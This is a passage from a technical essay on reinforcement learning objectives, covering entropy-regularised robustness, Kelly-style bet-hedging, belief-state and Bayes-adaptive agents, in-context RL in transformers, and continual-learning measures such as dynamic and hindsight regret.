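2. Take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so each change in a transition's probability becomes a term that adds to or subtracts from the reward.
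3. Apply the earlier result about altered rewards.

Again, the published statement leaves out ε. Suppose an episode has one step, one possible next state and two equally likely actions, and the reward is always 1. Without ε, the formula gives a guaranteed return of 2. Setting ε to log 2, the smallest value that keeps the original dynamics in the set, gives the correct return of 1.

The logarithm makes the agent cautious, so it prefers even rewards to uneven ones with the same total. Ignoring the entropy terms, two steps with rewards of 5 and 5 give T exp(J̄) = 10, while rewards of 1 and 9 give 6. An agent trained on the ordinary reward has no such preference, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. Computing r̄ also requires knowing how random the dynamics are, unless they are equally random everywhere.

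Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding an entropy term to the ordinary return can at best give a bound on the worst-case return over a set of dynamics. Suppose the sum equalled the worst-case return exactly. If every state gave the same reward, changing the dynamics could not affect the return, so the term would have to be zero. But the term depends only on the policy and the original dynamics, so it would have to be zero for every other reward as well. They also prove that an entropy bonus can do unlimited harm to an agent that is meant to do well in its worst runs, because the bonus does not favour paths with predictable returns.

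A term that protects exactly against changed dynamics must therefore depend on the rewards. Derman and colleagues derive one for sets of limited radius. At each state, they subtract

‖π(·|s)‖ (c + γ d ‖V‖)

where c and d are the radii for rewards and dynamics, V is the vector of state values, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The penalty is larger when more value is at stake. It also encourages variety, because ‖π(·|s)‖ is 1 for a fixed choice and 0.71 for an even split between two actions. On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy this way took 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds when the program solved the worst-case problem directly.

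*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) linked a broad class of penalties to altered rewards. Derman and colleagues then proved that a penalty on the policy alone protects against uncertain rewards but not uncertain dynamics.

### The 2021 experiments

Eysenbach and Levine also tested whether entropy helps in practice, mostly by comparing soft actor-critic (SAC) with standard algorithms in simulation.

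In the first test, a robot arm learnt to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. The researchers then placed three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the usual route. The policy trained with α = 0.01 had learnt many routes and often got round the blocks. The policy trained with α = 0.00001 nearly always took the same route and hit them. In a similar test, SAC did better when the button the robot had to press was closer or further away than in training.

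In another test, they moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into an episode. All the policies did well without this disturbance, but only the one with the highest temperature coped with large displacements. They also changed the masses of simulated robots and compared SAC with two methods that train an adversary alongside the agent. With a high temperature, SAC was at least competitive with both, despite being much simpler.

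In the hardest test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search program looked for the worst place to move the hole. Both SAC and the standard policy succeeded almost every time after small moves. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, only SAC still succeeded, and neither could handle larger moves.

Adding constant noise to a standard policy did not achieve the same result. In a navigation task, SAC acted precisely while passing heavily penalised areas and varied its route afterwards, which often took it round a new L-shaped obstacle. The standard policy with added noise could also get round the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalised areas.

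These tests show that learning several routes can help when one of them fails. They support the dynamics theorem only indirectly, because Eysenbach and Levine do not describe training on the pessimistic reward. In a further test on four control tasks, SAC scored best under the worst-case reward r − log π(a|s). This test is partly circular, because the average of that reward is the entropy objective, which SAC was built to maximise.

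### Later tests

Policy entropy may vary an agent's movements around one route without leading it to discover another. Ashlag and colleagues therefore compared it with state-visitation entropy. They trained agents on an empty grid, using the largest bonus that lowered performance there by less than 5%, and then changed the grid. Agents with a state-entropy bonus clearly did best when a large wall blocked part of the grid, and they also did best when the goal moved. When small obstacles were spread across the grid, both bonuses helped, policy entropy slightly more. The agents with the state-entropy bonus also had some policy entropy to stabilise training.

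State entropy has a weakness because the program must estimate it from sample runs. When each estimate used only a few runs, the state-entropy bonus could make a robot less robust than policy entropy did. The robot's performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer who tested only there would miss the problem.

More entropy does not always mean more robustness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests in which noise corrupted the agent's observations of two chaotic systems. Raising the temperature improved robustness in both systems up to a point. Raising it further kept helping in one but reduced robustness in the other. Zhang and colleagues showed that entropy can also mislead an agent in tasks that need precise actions.

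Methods designed for robustness can do better than the entropy bonus alone. *DR-SAC* (2025) describes an explicitly robust version of SAC. The robust version's average reward was over 40% higher than ordinary SAC's when a simulated system's mass changed by 120%. On a cart-pole task with added noise, the robust version improved on SAC by over 75% at two noise levels.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *RobustRLlib*, covering 17 robust methods and 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. They built the robust methods on standard algorithms, including SAC. The robust methods did better than the standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. This makes it risky to infer general robustness from tests with a few obstacles or altered masses.

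### Bet-hedging

A separate argument for variety comes from gambling and biology. Suppose a farmer grows a crop in a region where 70% of years are wet and 30% are dry, and nobody can predict which comes next. Each year the farmer plants all the seed, some suited to wet years and the rest to dry ones. Seed suited to that year's weather doubles, and the other seed dies.

Planting everything for wet years multiplies the seed by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 a year on average, the highest possible expected growth, but the first dry year destroys the whole stock. After ten years, the expected stock is 29 times the original, with a 2.8% chance of having 1,024 times as much and a 97.2% chance of having nothing.

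If the farmer plants a share b for wet years, the stock is multiplied by 2b in a wet year and 2(1 − b) in a dry one. These factors compound, so the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

W = 0.7 log(2b) + 0.3 log(2(1 − b))

| Share planted for wet years | Expected growth per year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | Extinction |
| 90% | 32% | −6.9% |
| 70% | 16% | 8.6% |
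| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The best long-run choice matches the odds. This is Kelly's rule from 1956, which he derived for betting on horse races. Writing p for the odds of wet and dry years, we can also express the growth rate as

W = log 2 − H(p) − KL(p‖b)

where b now stands for the split between the two kinds of seed. The KL term vanishes only when the split equals the odds, and *Playing it safe* (2023) applies the same formula to bacteria that spread their bets over possible environments. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) points out that the best split does not depend on how much each winning bet pays. If dry-year seed tripled instead of doubling, the farmer should still plant 30% of it.

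Biologists call this kind of strategy bet-hedging. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) describes it as giving up some success in the present environment for more success if it changes. Its examples include cells facing antibiotics and a wildflower from the southwestern United States that many believe hedges in this way.

Kelly's rule does not favour variety as such. The even split has the highest entropy, but the farmer's stock of seed never grows under it. The rule depends on unmatched seed dying, but *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) notes that in nature several types of organism can often grow in the same environment. If half of the unmatched seed survived, the best share for wet years would rise to 83%. If 90% survived, it would rise to 100%.

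The farmer also does not need to act randomly, because the protection comes from dividing the seed, which the farmer can do by a fixed rule. A farmer who instead drew lots each year, with the same 70/30 odds, and planted the whole field accordingly would keep the stock only 58% of the time.

A defender of reward maximisation can therefore accept the example and argue that the mistake was to use the amount of seed as the reward. If each year's reward is instead the logarithm of that year's growth factor, the split maximises expected reward. The optimal policy is deterministic because it plants 70% of the seed for wet years every time. Maximising this reward is still maximising expected utility, with a utility function that treats extinction as infinitely bad.

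The logarithm follows from compounding and need not reflect a special dislike of risk. With near certainty, Kelly's rule eventually overtakes any strategy that differs from it substantially. The case for the rule is less clear over a short period. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) adds finite time horizons and the risk of extinction, because the fastest-growing strategy is far from the least variable. For a similar reason, most gamblers bet less than they would under Kelly's rule, according to *Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022).

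Information about the environment can replace hedging. A farmer with a perfect forecast would plant only the right seed and double the stock every year, instead of increasing it by 8.6%. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) explains that a signal about the environment can raise the logarithmic growth rate by up to the mutual information between the signal and the environment.

### Enduring a change without learning from it

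Neither a robust policy nor a fixed split of seed uses what happens after the change. If the climate shifted so that 70% of years were dry, a farmer who kept the old split would lose about 23% of the stock a year in the long run. A farmer who noticed the shift and reversed the split would return to 8.6% growth a year.

Robustness tests can hide this difference. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures the immediate effect of a change separately from how fast and how far the agent recovers. Continued training does not ensure recovery. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that when friction suddenly rose to 2.5 times its original value in a simulated running task, SAC became severely unstable and did not regain its earlier performance. A variant with an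 added KL penalty lost less performance and adapted faster.

A robust policy can keep favouring the worse action after rewards change. In the choice between two actions, suppose the rewards change permanently from 2 and 1 to 1.40 and 2.73, which is within the robust set for α = 1. The entropy-optimal policy then earns an average reward of 1.76 per choice, above its guarantee of 1.62. It takes the second action 27% of the time, so it keeps receiving evidence that this action's reward is now almost twice the first's. But its probabilities are fixed, so it still takes the first action 73% of the time.

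## How a reward maximiser adapts to a changing environment

The robust agent kept choosing the worse action because its policy ignored the rewards it received. Maximising expected return does not require an agent to ignore them, so defenders of reward maximisation answer the objection about change by treating whatever changes as a hidden part of the state. The policy with the highest expected return then has to track that hidden part.

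### Change as a hidden state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state changes according to fixed probabilities, as in an ordinary MDP, but the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* points out that data from a POMDP can look non-stationary even though those probabilities never change. For example, if the can-collecting robot cannot read its battery's age, breakdowns seem to become more common for no reason.

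Past observations carry information about the hidden state. The agent could store all of them, but it needs only a belief state, which is its current probability for each possible hidden state. Suppose the agent gives hidden state z the probability b(z), takes action a and then observes o, which includes any reward. Its new probability for hidden state z′ is

b′(z′) = Σ_z b(z) Pr(o, z′ | z, a) / Pr(o | b, a)

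The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the environment could have produced o and moved to z′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief state contains everything in the history that helps predict future observations and rewards. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, so the usual MDP theory applies.

### Two arms that swap

Suppose an agent repeatedly pulls one of two arms. At any time, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. After each pull, the arms swap roles with probability 0.05, and the agent is not told when they swap.

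A memoryless policy sees the same situation at every step, so all it can do is pull arm A with some fixed probability p. In the long run each arm is the better one half the time. The agent therefore pulls the better arm half the time whatever p is, and earns

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

per step. A coin toss and a fixed choice earn the same, so changing the policy's entropy makes no difference.

Now let the agent remember its last pull and its result. It repeats the pull after a payoff and switches after a failure. If it has just pulled the better arm, it stays there with probability 0.9. If it has just pulled the worse arm, it leaves with probability 0.9. Either way, it picks the arm that was better a moment ago with probability 0.9, and after a possible swap this arm is still the right one with probability

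0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The average reward is 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.788 per step.

An agent with a belief state can do slightly better. Let b be its probability that A is the better arm, and suppose b = 0.5. It pulls A and gets a payoff. By Bayes' rule, b rises to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and allowing for a swap brings it down to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The agent pulls A again and gets nothing. Bayes' rule now gives

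0.1 × 0.86 / (0.1 × 0.86 + 0.9 × 0.14) = 0.41

and after a possible swap b is 0.42, so the agent changes to B.

If A had produced a reward twice before failing, b would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.60 after the failure, and the agent would have stayed with A. The simple rule switches too early in such cases.

| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Any memoryless policy | 0.5 |
| Repeat after a payoff, switch after a failure | 0.788 |
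| The same rule, with a coin toss in place of one choice in ten | 0.759 |
| Pull the arm that the belief state favours | about 0.81 |
| Always know which arm is better | 0.9 |

Memory accounts for the whole improvement over 0.5, and adding randomness makes a policy with memory worse. The belief update also gives old evidence less and less weight, because allowing for a swap pulls b a little towards 0.5 at every step.

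The optimal policy here is a fixed, deterministic rule that maps beliefs to arms, but an agent that follows it never settles on one arm. This answers part of Abel and colleagues' objection, because the search for a policy can end with a rule under which the agent keeps learning.

### What information is worth

In the swapping example the agent never has to explore, because a failure on one arm is exactly as informative as a payoff on the other. Usually some actions teach the agent more than others. The Bayes-adaptive MDP, a formulation that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes to Duff, covers the case where the agent doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities or rewards. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it after every step. Its state is now the pair (s, b) of visible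 state and belief, and the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = maxₐ E[ r + γ V(s′, b′) ]

The average is over the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by b. An action that brings information changes b′, and this raises the action's value if a better-informed agent would get more reward afterwards.

For example, suppose an agent has two pulls and does not discount future reward. A safe arm always gives a reward of 0.55. An unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The unknown arm gives 0.5 on average, so an agent with only one pull should choose the safe arm.

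With two pulls, the agent should try the unknown arm first. Half the time it pays, which raises the probability that it is the good kind to 0.9 and its expected payoff to 0.82, so the agent pulls it again. Otherwise the agent turns to the safe arm. The expected total is

0.5 + ½ × 0.82 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.185

compared with 1.10 for pulling the safe arm twice. The first pull costs 0.05 in immediate reward and raises the expected reward of the second by 0.135. Nobody had to add an exploration bonus.

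According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the optimal policy selects actions both for the reward they bring and for information that leads to more reward later. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that such a policy does not try to reduce irrelevant uncertainty. Watching television static, which can trap a surprise-seeking agent, has no value in this Bellman equation because it would never improve a later choice.

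### When uncertainty makes randomness optimal

An agent can face a hidden state even when its sensors show everything. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that trains in a few zoos and then has to find the otters in a new one. It can read a map at the entrance or peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps. But it may misread the new zoo's map because it has trained on so few. The otters' location is then hidden from the robot even though the map shows it, and peeking is better if the robot would read fewer than 95% of new maps correctly.

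In an epistemic POMDP, the environment is drawn at random from the agent's beliefs after training at the start of each episode. It stays the same throughout the episode, and the agent isn't told which one it is. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the new environment.

The best policy for an epistemic POMDP generally uses memory, and the best memoryless policy may be random. Suppose an agent must guess an image's label, loses 1 for each wrong guess and continues until it is right. If p(y) is its probability that the label is y, and it guesses y with probability π(y) each time, it makes on average

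Σ p(y) (1/π(y) − 1)

wrong guesses. This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). The table gives the results for two labels with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always the likelier label | No limit: one time in five it never succeeds |
| Each label half the time | 1.0 |
| Likelier label 80% of the time | 1.0 |
| Likelier label 67% of the time (square-root rule) | 0.8 |
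| Likelier label first, then the other | 0.2 |

Maximising expected reward is enough to produce random behaviour here, as it was for the memoryless robot beside its charger. An agent that remembers its first guess does four times better without randomness.

An entropy bonus can reproduce the square-root rule, but only if the rewards match the agent's beliefs. With α = 1 and a reward of r(y) for each label, the policy follows the rule only when p(y) is proportional to exp(2r(y)). In general, the bonus adds randomness regardless of what the agent knows. Ghosh and colleagues show the problem with a branching path. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and an agent that ends up elsewhere returns to the start. With ten junctions, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first and then keeps going the same way, so it needs two attempts on average. A policy that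 also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later junction needs about five, and one that tosses a coin at every junction needs 1,024.

LEEP approximates the ideal by training four policies on overlapping random samples of the same training levels. A penalty discourages each policy from differing too much from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one member favours. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP clearly beat PPO with an entropy bonus on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When the maze game had only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Its members also had an entropy bonus, so the bonus cannot explain the advantage. However, four policies only crudely approximate a full set of beliefs.

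### Learning to adapt

Few designers can write down a prior over realistic environments. Meta-reinforcement learning replaces it with a collection of training environments. In its simplest form, training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an environment from the collection, including any changes that will happen in it.
2. Let a neural network with memory act there for a long stretch, giving it every observation, action and reward as input.
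3. Adjust the network's weights to increase the total reward over the whole stretch.

After training, the designer freezes the network's weights, but the network can still adapt because its memory changes with experience. Averaging return over the collection of training environments is the same as averaging over a prior, so a network that maximised this average perfectly would act as a Bayes-adaptive agent whose prior is that collection. It would not need to store explicit probabilities.

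In-context reinforcement learning applies the same idea to transformers, the networks behind language models. The agent's history goes into the transformer's context, which is the text or data it can take into account at once. Some versions learn from reward, while others learn by imitating either the progress of another learning algorithm or an expert that knows the right action.

Copying an informed expert does not lead to the Bayes-adaptive optimum. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes many of these systems as learning a Bayes-adaptive rule, but its formula averages the best policies for each possible task, weighted by the agent's belief. This amounts to Thompson sampling, which *Knowledge is reward* (2021) describes as drawing one environment from the belief and acting optimally for it.

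In the swapping-arms example, a Thompson sampling agent that believes A is the better arm with probability 0.86 pulls A 86% of the time. Its expected reward from the next pull is 0.71, compared with 0.79 if it always pulled A. The difference is larger in an example from Ghosh and colleagues with two equally likely worlds. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first world and −2 in the second, another gives the reverse, and a third gives 0 in both. The third action has the highest expected reward for a single choice, but Thompson sampling never takes it because it is not the best action in either world, and so averages −0.5.

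### Tests in changing environments

In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a grid with holes in it. The player earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The model never saw the map and had to infer it from the moves and rewards in its context. The training data came from 250 maps, and the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes within a training sequence.

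The test changed the map after 30 episodes without signalling the change to the model. The holes, start, goal and grid size could all differ. Averaged over 50 trials, the model's reward dropped at the change and then climbed back to almost its earlier level, with no change to the model's weights.

The model's recovery after the map changed is better evidence of adaptation than its improvement at the start of a trial. Rentschler and Roberts report that on new maps the model reached the goal in about 10% of early episodes and then improved by about 900%. But they forced it to act mostly at random at first and phased this out over the first 20 episodes, so some of the improvement came from the end of the random moves. According to the schedule they describe, the model was choosing all its own moves when the map changed.

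The model needed the forced exploration because it otherwise settled into poor routes. It usually avoided the holes but often walked in loops until it ran out of moves. Rentschler and Roberts suspect a mismatch between the training data, which mixed successes and failures, and the start of a trial, where nearly every episode fails. The training objective probably contributed too. It counted reward only until the end of the current episode, so it gave no credit for finding a goal that would help in later episodes. In a Bellman equation, information adds value only if the return includes the rewards it will help to earn. Rentschler and Roberts suggest rewarding actions for their effect on future episodes.

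A second line of evidence concerns regret, measured here against an agent that always knows the best current action. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can achieve a total regret over T steps of about

min{ √(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T }

ignoring constants and logarithms. J is the number of stretches without a change, and Δ is the total size of the changes. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate. Their proof builds a transformer that imitates two standard techniques, using only recent data and starting afresh when it detects a change.

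If the environment changes three times in 10,000 steps, then J = 4 and √(JT) is 200, or 0.02 per step. With the swapping arms, J grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. Even the optimal agent earns about 0.09 less per step than one that always knows the better arm, so the loss per step never disappears.

The guarantee requires a large model and a number of training runs that grows slightly faster than T³, where T is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps that means billions of runs, but the experiments used 100,000 training samples for each setting. The transformer still did about as well as specialised algorithms, and sometimes better. In one test, where rewards rose and fell in a regular wave, it had trained on waves that repeated every 50 to 200 steps and also handled one that repeated every 40. This shows some ability to go beyond the training range, but the rewards changed in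 the same kind of way as in training.

Run and Ding argue that most evaluations do not yet show that a model can adapt to change. Many test a model on new tasks that stay fixed, so every past observation remains useful. After a change, past successes can mislead the model, and a longer context may contain more of them. They propose giving a model the same recent evidence twice, once with outdated successes added and once without, to measure how much the old evidence misleads it. They also want tests in which the original conditions return. A model that uses only recent experience would pass a test with one permanent change, but it would have to relearn the original conditions when they returned.

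### Where the reply runs out

The reply assumes that the agent's prior includes the changes that actually occur. Suppose an agent faces the swapping arms but is certain that they never swap. If A has produced a reward in 18 of 20 pulls, the agent's odds in favour of A are 9¹⁶ to 1. After a swap, it takes about 20 more pulls to change its mind, whereas an agent with the right prior always switches after two failures in a row. The problem gets worse over time because recent evidence has to outweigh a longer history. In the long run, the agent's average reward falls to 0.5, no better than an agent without memory would get.

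A designer can make the swap rate part of the hidden state, so that the agent learns how often the arms swap. The agent would still be wrong if a third kind of arm appeared or if the payoffs drifted. A broader prior covers more possibilities but gives each less weight, so the agent needs more evidence before it responds. Worst-case protection can limit the damage from changes that the agent considers unlikely, if the designer included them in the robust set.

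The optimal policy is also hard to compute. Each pull in the two-arm problem has four combinations of arm and result, so ten pulls have about a million possible histories. A single number can summarise each history in this problem, but in larger problems the number of belief states to consider grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a method that draws possible environments from the belief and simulates the future in each. It saves time by not updating the belief during a simulation, and it provably approaches the optimal policy as the number of samples grows. The difficulty of exact computation is a reason to accept an imperfect agent, but not a reason to reject the objective,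 since any objective that rewards good adaptation would require a similar calculation.

Meta-learning moves most of this computation into training, so the training environments have to contain the right kinds of change. Run and Ding suggest checking whether the training data include cases in which once-helpful evidence becomes wrong, and whether training rewards the model for changing its behaviour. Data from unchanging tasks teach a model to keep relying on old evidence, much like the agent that was certain the arms never swap. Adding more environments does not necessarily help, because even a huge collection of random mazes may never include a change in what the action "left" does.

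Language models without such training are a weak substitute. Run and Ding cite studies of simple choice problems in which these models often needed prepared summaries of their results, or help from a separate algorithm, to explore reliably.

A model with frozen weights also cannot remember more than its context and stored notes can hold. Designers can let the weights keep changing after deployment. This becomes more important when the environment is too large for any prior the agent could represent.

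## Objectives for agents that never stop learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed call this situation the big world hypothesis. In many decision problems, they wrote in 2024, "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh). Such an agent cannot represent the optimal policy even with unlimited data, according to the research institute Amii's summary of an earlier talk by Javed. In that talk, Javed recommended algorithms that learn continually and need little computation. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed have since founded Oak Lab to build agents of this kind.

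A small agent may need to keep learning even if the rules of its world never change. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, and the two swap rewards every 1,000 steps. An agent that could count to 2,000 could follow a fixed rule and get the reward on every step. An agent that can store only one preferred action averages 0.5 per step if it never changes that action. If it switches after every failure, it misses the reward on only one step in each 1,000 and averages 0.999. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite a similar 2007 result, in which Sutton and colleagues found that continual tracking beat convergence in an unchanging environment that the agent could only partly observe.

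### Learning without a final solution

Abel and colleagues criticise the habit of treating learning as the search for a solution. They trace this habit partly to the MDP, which always has an optimal policy to find, and also see it in benchmark games where learning can stop once the agent plays well. They propose studying agents that keep improving instead, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure progress when no optimal solution can be found, or whether standard tools such as regret still apply.

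Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, say which problems call for endless learning. Informally, a problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. The formal definition has three parts:

- A basis is a set of simple agents, such as all the policies that a particular neural network can represent with different weights.
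- A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience. The agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like one member for ever.
- A problem is continual if none of the agents with the highest performance ever stops in this sense.

One experiment used a grid world that had a 0.001 probability at each step of switching between ten sets of rules. Two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, each took a random action 15% of the time. One kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other gradually reduced the rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average, which is unsurprising because the grid world was designed to keep changing.

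Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the basis. In the example of two arms that swap roles without warning, if the basis contains only memoryless policies, the best agent must keep switching between "pull A" and "pull B", so the problem is continual. If the basis includes the optimal rule mapping belief states to arms, the agent can adopt that rule for good, so the problem is not continual, even though the agent pulls the same arms in the same order. Abel and colleagues prove that nearly every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis, but they argue that designers cannot choose the basis freely, because hardware limits the size of a network and only some learning rules are practical.

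This makes the second objection to reward maximisation partly a matter of description, because the same agent can be described as learning endlessly or as following a fixed policy with memory. The definition also keeps the usual goal, since performance can be average or discounted reward. Abel and colleagues assume that a reward function captures the agent's whole purpose.

### Dynamic regret

One way to score an agent in a changing environment is to compare it with the best policy at each moment. Dynamic regret over T rounds is

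D(T) = Σₜ [ Vₜ* − Vₜ(πₜ) ]

where Vₜ* is the highest expected return that any policy could get under the rules in force in round t, and Vₜ(πₜ) is the expected return of the policy the agent used. In a problem with arms, each round is one pull and V is its expected reward.

Algorithms designed for fixed environments can be adapted to keep dynamic regret low. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) does this without needing to know in advance how much the environment will change. If the original algorithm's regret in a fixed environment grows like c Tᵖ, the leading terms of the new bound are

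(c Δ¹⁻ᵖ T)^(1/(2−p)) + c Tᵖ

where Δ is the total amount of change. Many algorithms have p = ½, which gives the same Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T as the bound for transformers in the previous section. Leaving out constants, 10,000 rounds without change give a bound of 100, or 0.01 per round. With Δ = 1 the bound is 564, and with Δ = 8 it is 1,028. Eight times as much change therefore roughly doubles the bound.

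Dynamic regret reflects both the agent's mistakes and the difficulty of the problem, because the comparison policy knows about each change as it happens. On the swapping arms, minimising expected dynamic regret is also equivalent to maximising expected reward, because the agent's actions do not affect the swaps, so the comparison policy earns the same total whatever the agent does.

### Hindsight rationality

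Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further than Abel and colleagues. They reject MDPs as the model of the environment, optimal policies as the product of learning, expected total reward as the measure of performance, and tests that restart the environment after each episode. An agent in the real world can never return to an earlier state, so nobody can estimate its expected return by rerunning it from the start. They propose judging an agent by how well it acts in the situations it actually meets.

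Their measure uses deviations, which are systematic changes to the agent's behaviour. A deviation φ replaces each policy that the agent would have used with another. For example, one deviation replaces every policy with "always pull A". The regret for not having made the change is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Gₜ | φ, hₜ] − E[Gₜ | hₜ] )

where hₜ is the agent's real history up to time t, and

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴrₜ₊_H

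is the discounted reward over the next H steps. The first average assumes that the agent adopts the deviation from time t onwards, and the second that it carries on as before. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if, in any environment, none of them keeps a positive regret in the long run.

In the swapping-arms example, regret depends heavily on the set of deviations used for comparison. A player who chooses each arm by tossing a coin never learns anything, but earns 0.5 per step, the same as always pulling A or always pulling B, and so has no regret against either.

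The coin-tosser has regret once the deviations include one that repeats the last pull after a payoff and switches after a failure. This rule would have earned more, 0.788 per step, from any point in the coin-tosser's history. The table gives all amounts per step, and a negative regret means the player did better than the comparison.

| Player | Average reward | Dynamic regret | Regret against a fixed arm | Regret against reacting to the last outcome |
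|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Repeats after a payoff, switches after a failure | 0.788 | 0.112 | −0.288 | 0 |
| Follows the belief state | about 0.81 | about 0.09 | about −0.31 | about −0.02 |

The coin-tosser is not hindsight rational, even when compared only with fixed arms, because the definition covers every environment and the coin-tosser would have regret if one arm stayed better. But an agent that does pass this test need not beat the coin-tosser's 0.5 when the arms swap. Competing with fixed policies in arbitrary environments may already force an agent to keep learning, as Bowling and Elelimy argue, but the agent need not learn fast enough to follow the changes.

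Bowling and Elelimy answer three objections to their measure, one of which is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They reply that an agent can estimate this from its own data if it gives every relevant action some probability. To estimate the immediate reward from always pulling A, the coin-tosser can double each payoff from A, count every pull of B as zero, and average over all pulls. Randomness helps with self-assessment here because an agent that never pulls A has no data to reweight.

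The next objection is that a deviation would have led the agent into different situations. Bowling and Elelimy accept this and leave those situations out. They measure how much the agent would prefer to have changed course from each point it actually reached. They consider this a clear question, even if some doubt that it is a natural one.

Bowling and Elelimy concede the remaining objection, that hindsight regret cannot rank all agents. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and can never leave the one it enters. Every action gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. An agent that enters the second room has regret only for its first decision, so its average regret falls to zero over time, and it ends up with the same score as an agent that chose the first room. They think a partial ranking is possible, and that benchmarks may still have to use expected discounted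 return.

Hindsight regret therefore differs from ordinary reward maximisation in what it compares, but both quantities compared are still sums of discounted rewards. Bowling and Elelimy explicitly assume that the agent's goal satisfies the axioms behind the reward hypothesis. Under both hindsight regret and dynamic regret, adapting or varying its behaviour counts in an agent's favour only if it brings more reward.

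### Valuing adaptation itself

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, do propose an objective without reward. They treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computer that also runs its environment, so the agent is always smaller than its world. Its objective is interactivity:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence of observations and actions, and K(future | past) is that length when the program can also read the agent's past. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past.

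Suppose we leave out observations and look only at an agent's next 1,000 choices between left and right. If the agent always goes left, a very short program can generate those choices with or without access to the agent's past, so interactivity is close to zero. If it tosses a coin each time, the program needs about 1,000 bits either way, so interactivity is also close to zero. An entropy bonus would rank the coin-tosser highest, whereas interactivity is higher when the choices have structure that the agent's experience helps to predict.

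However, an agent can score high on the exact formula for interactivity without adapting. Suppose it stores one random pattern of 1,000 binary choices and repeats it forever. Describing the next 1,000 choices takes about 1,000 bits from scratch but very few given the past, so interactivity is about 1,000 bits. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptation as a speculative thesis.

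Nobody can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues' algorithm uses prediction errors. The agent has a predictor of its own future observations and actions. The algorithm compares the errors the predictor would make if it stopped learning now with those it makes while it keeps learning, and trains the policy to increase the difference. This largely closes the loophole, because once the predictor has learnt a repeating pattern, further learning brings no improvement and the score falls to zero. They prove that an agent with this objective does worse if it stops learning, and that its finite capacity limits its score.

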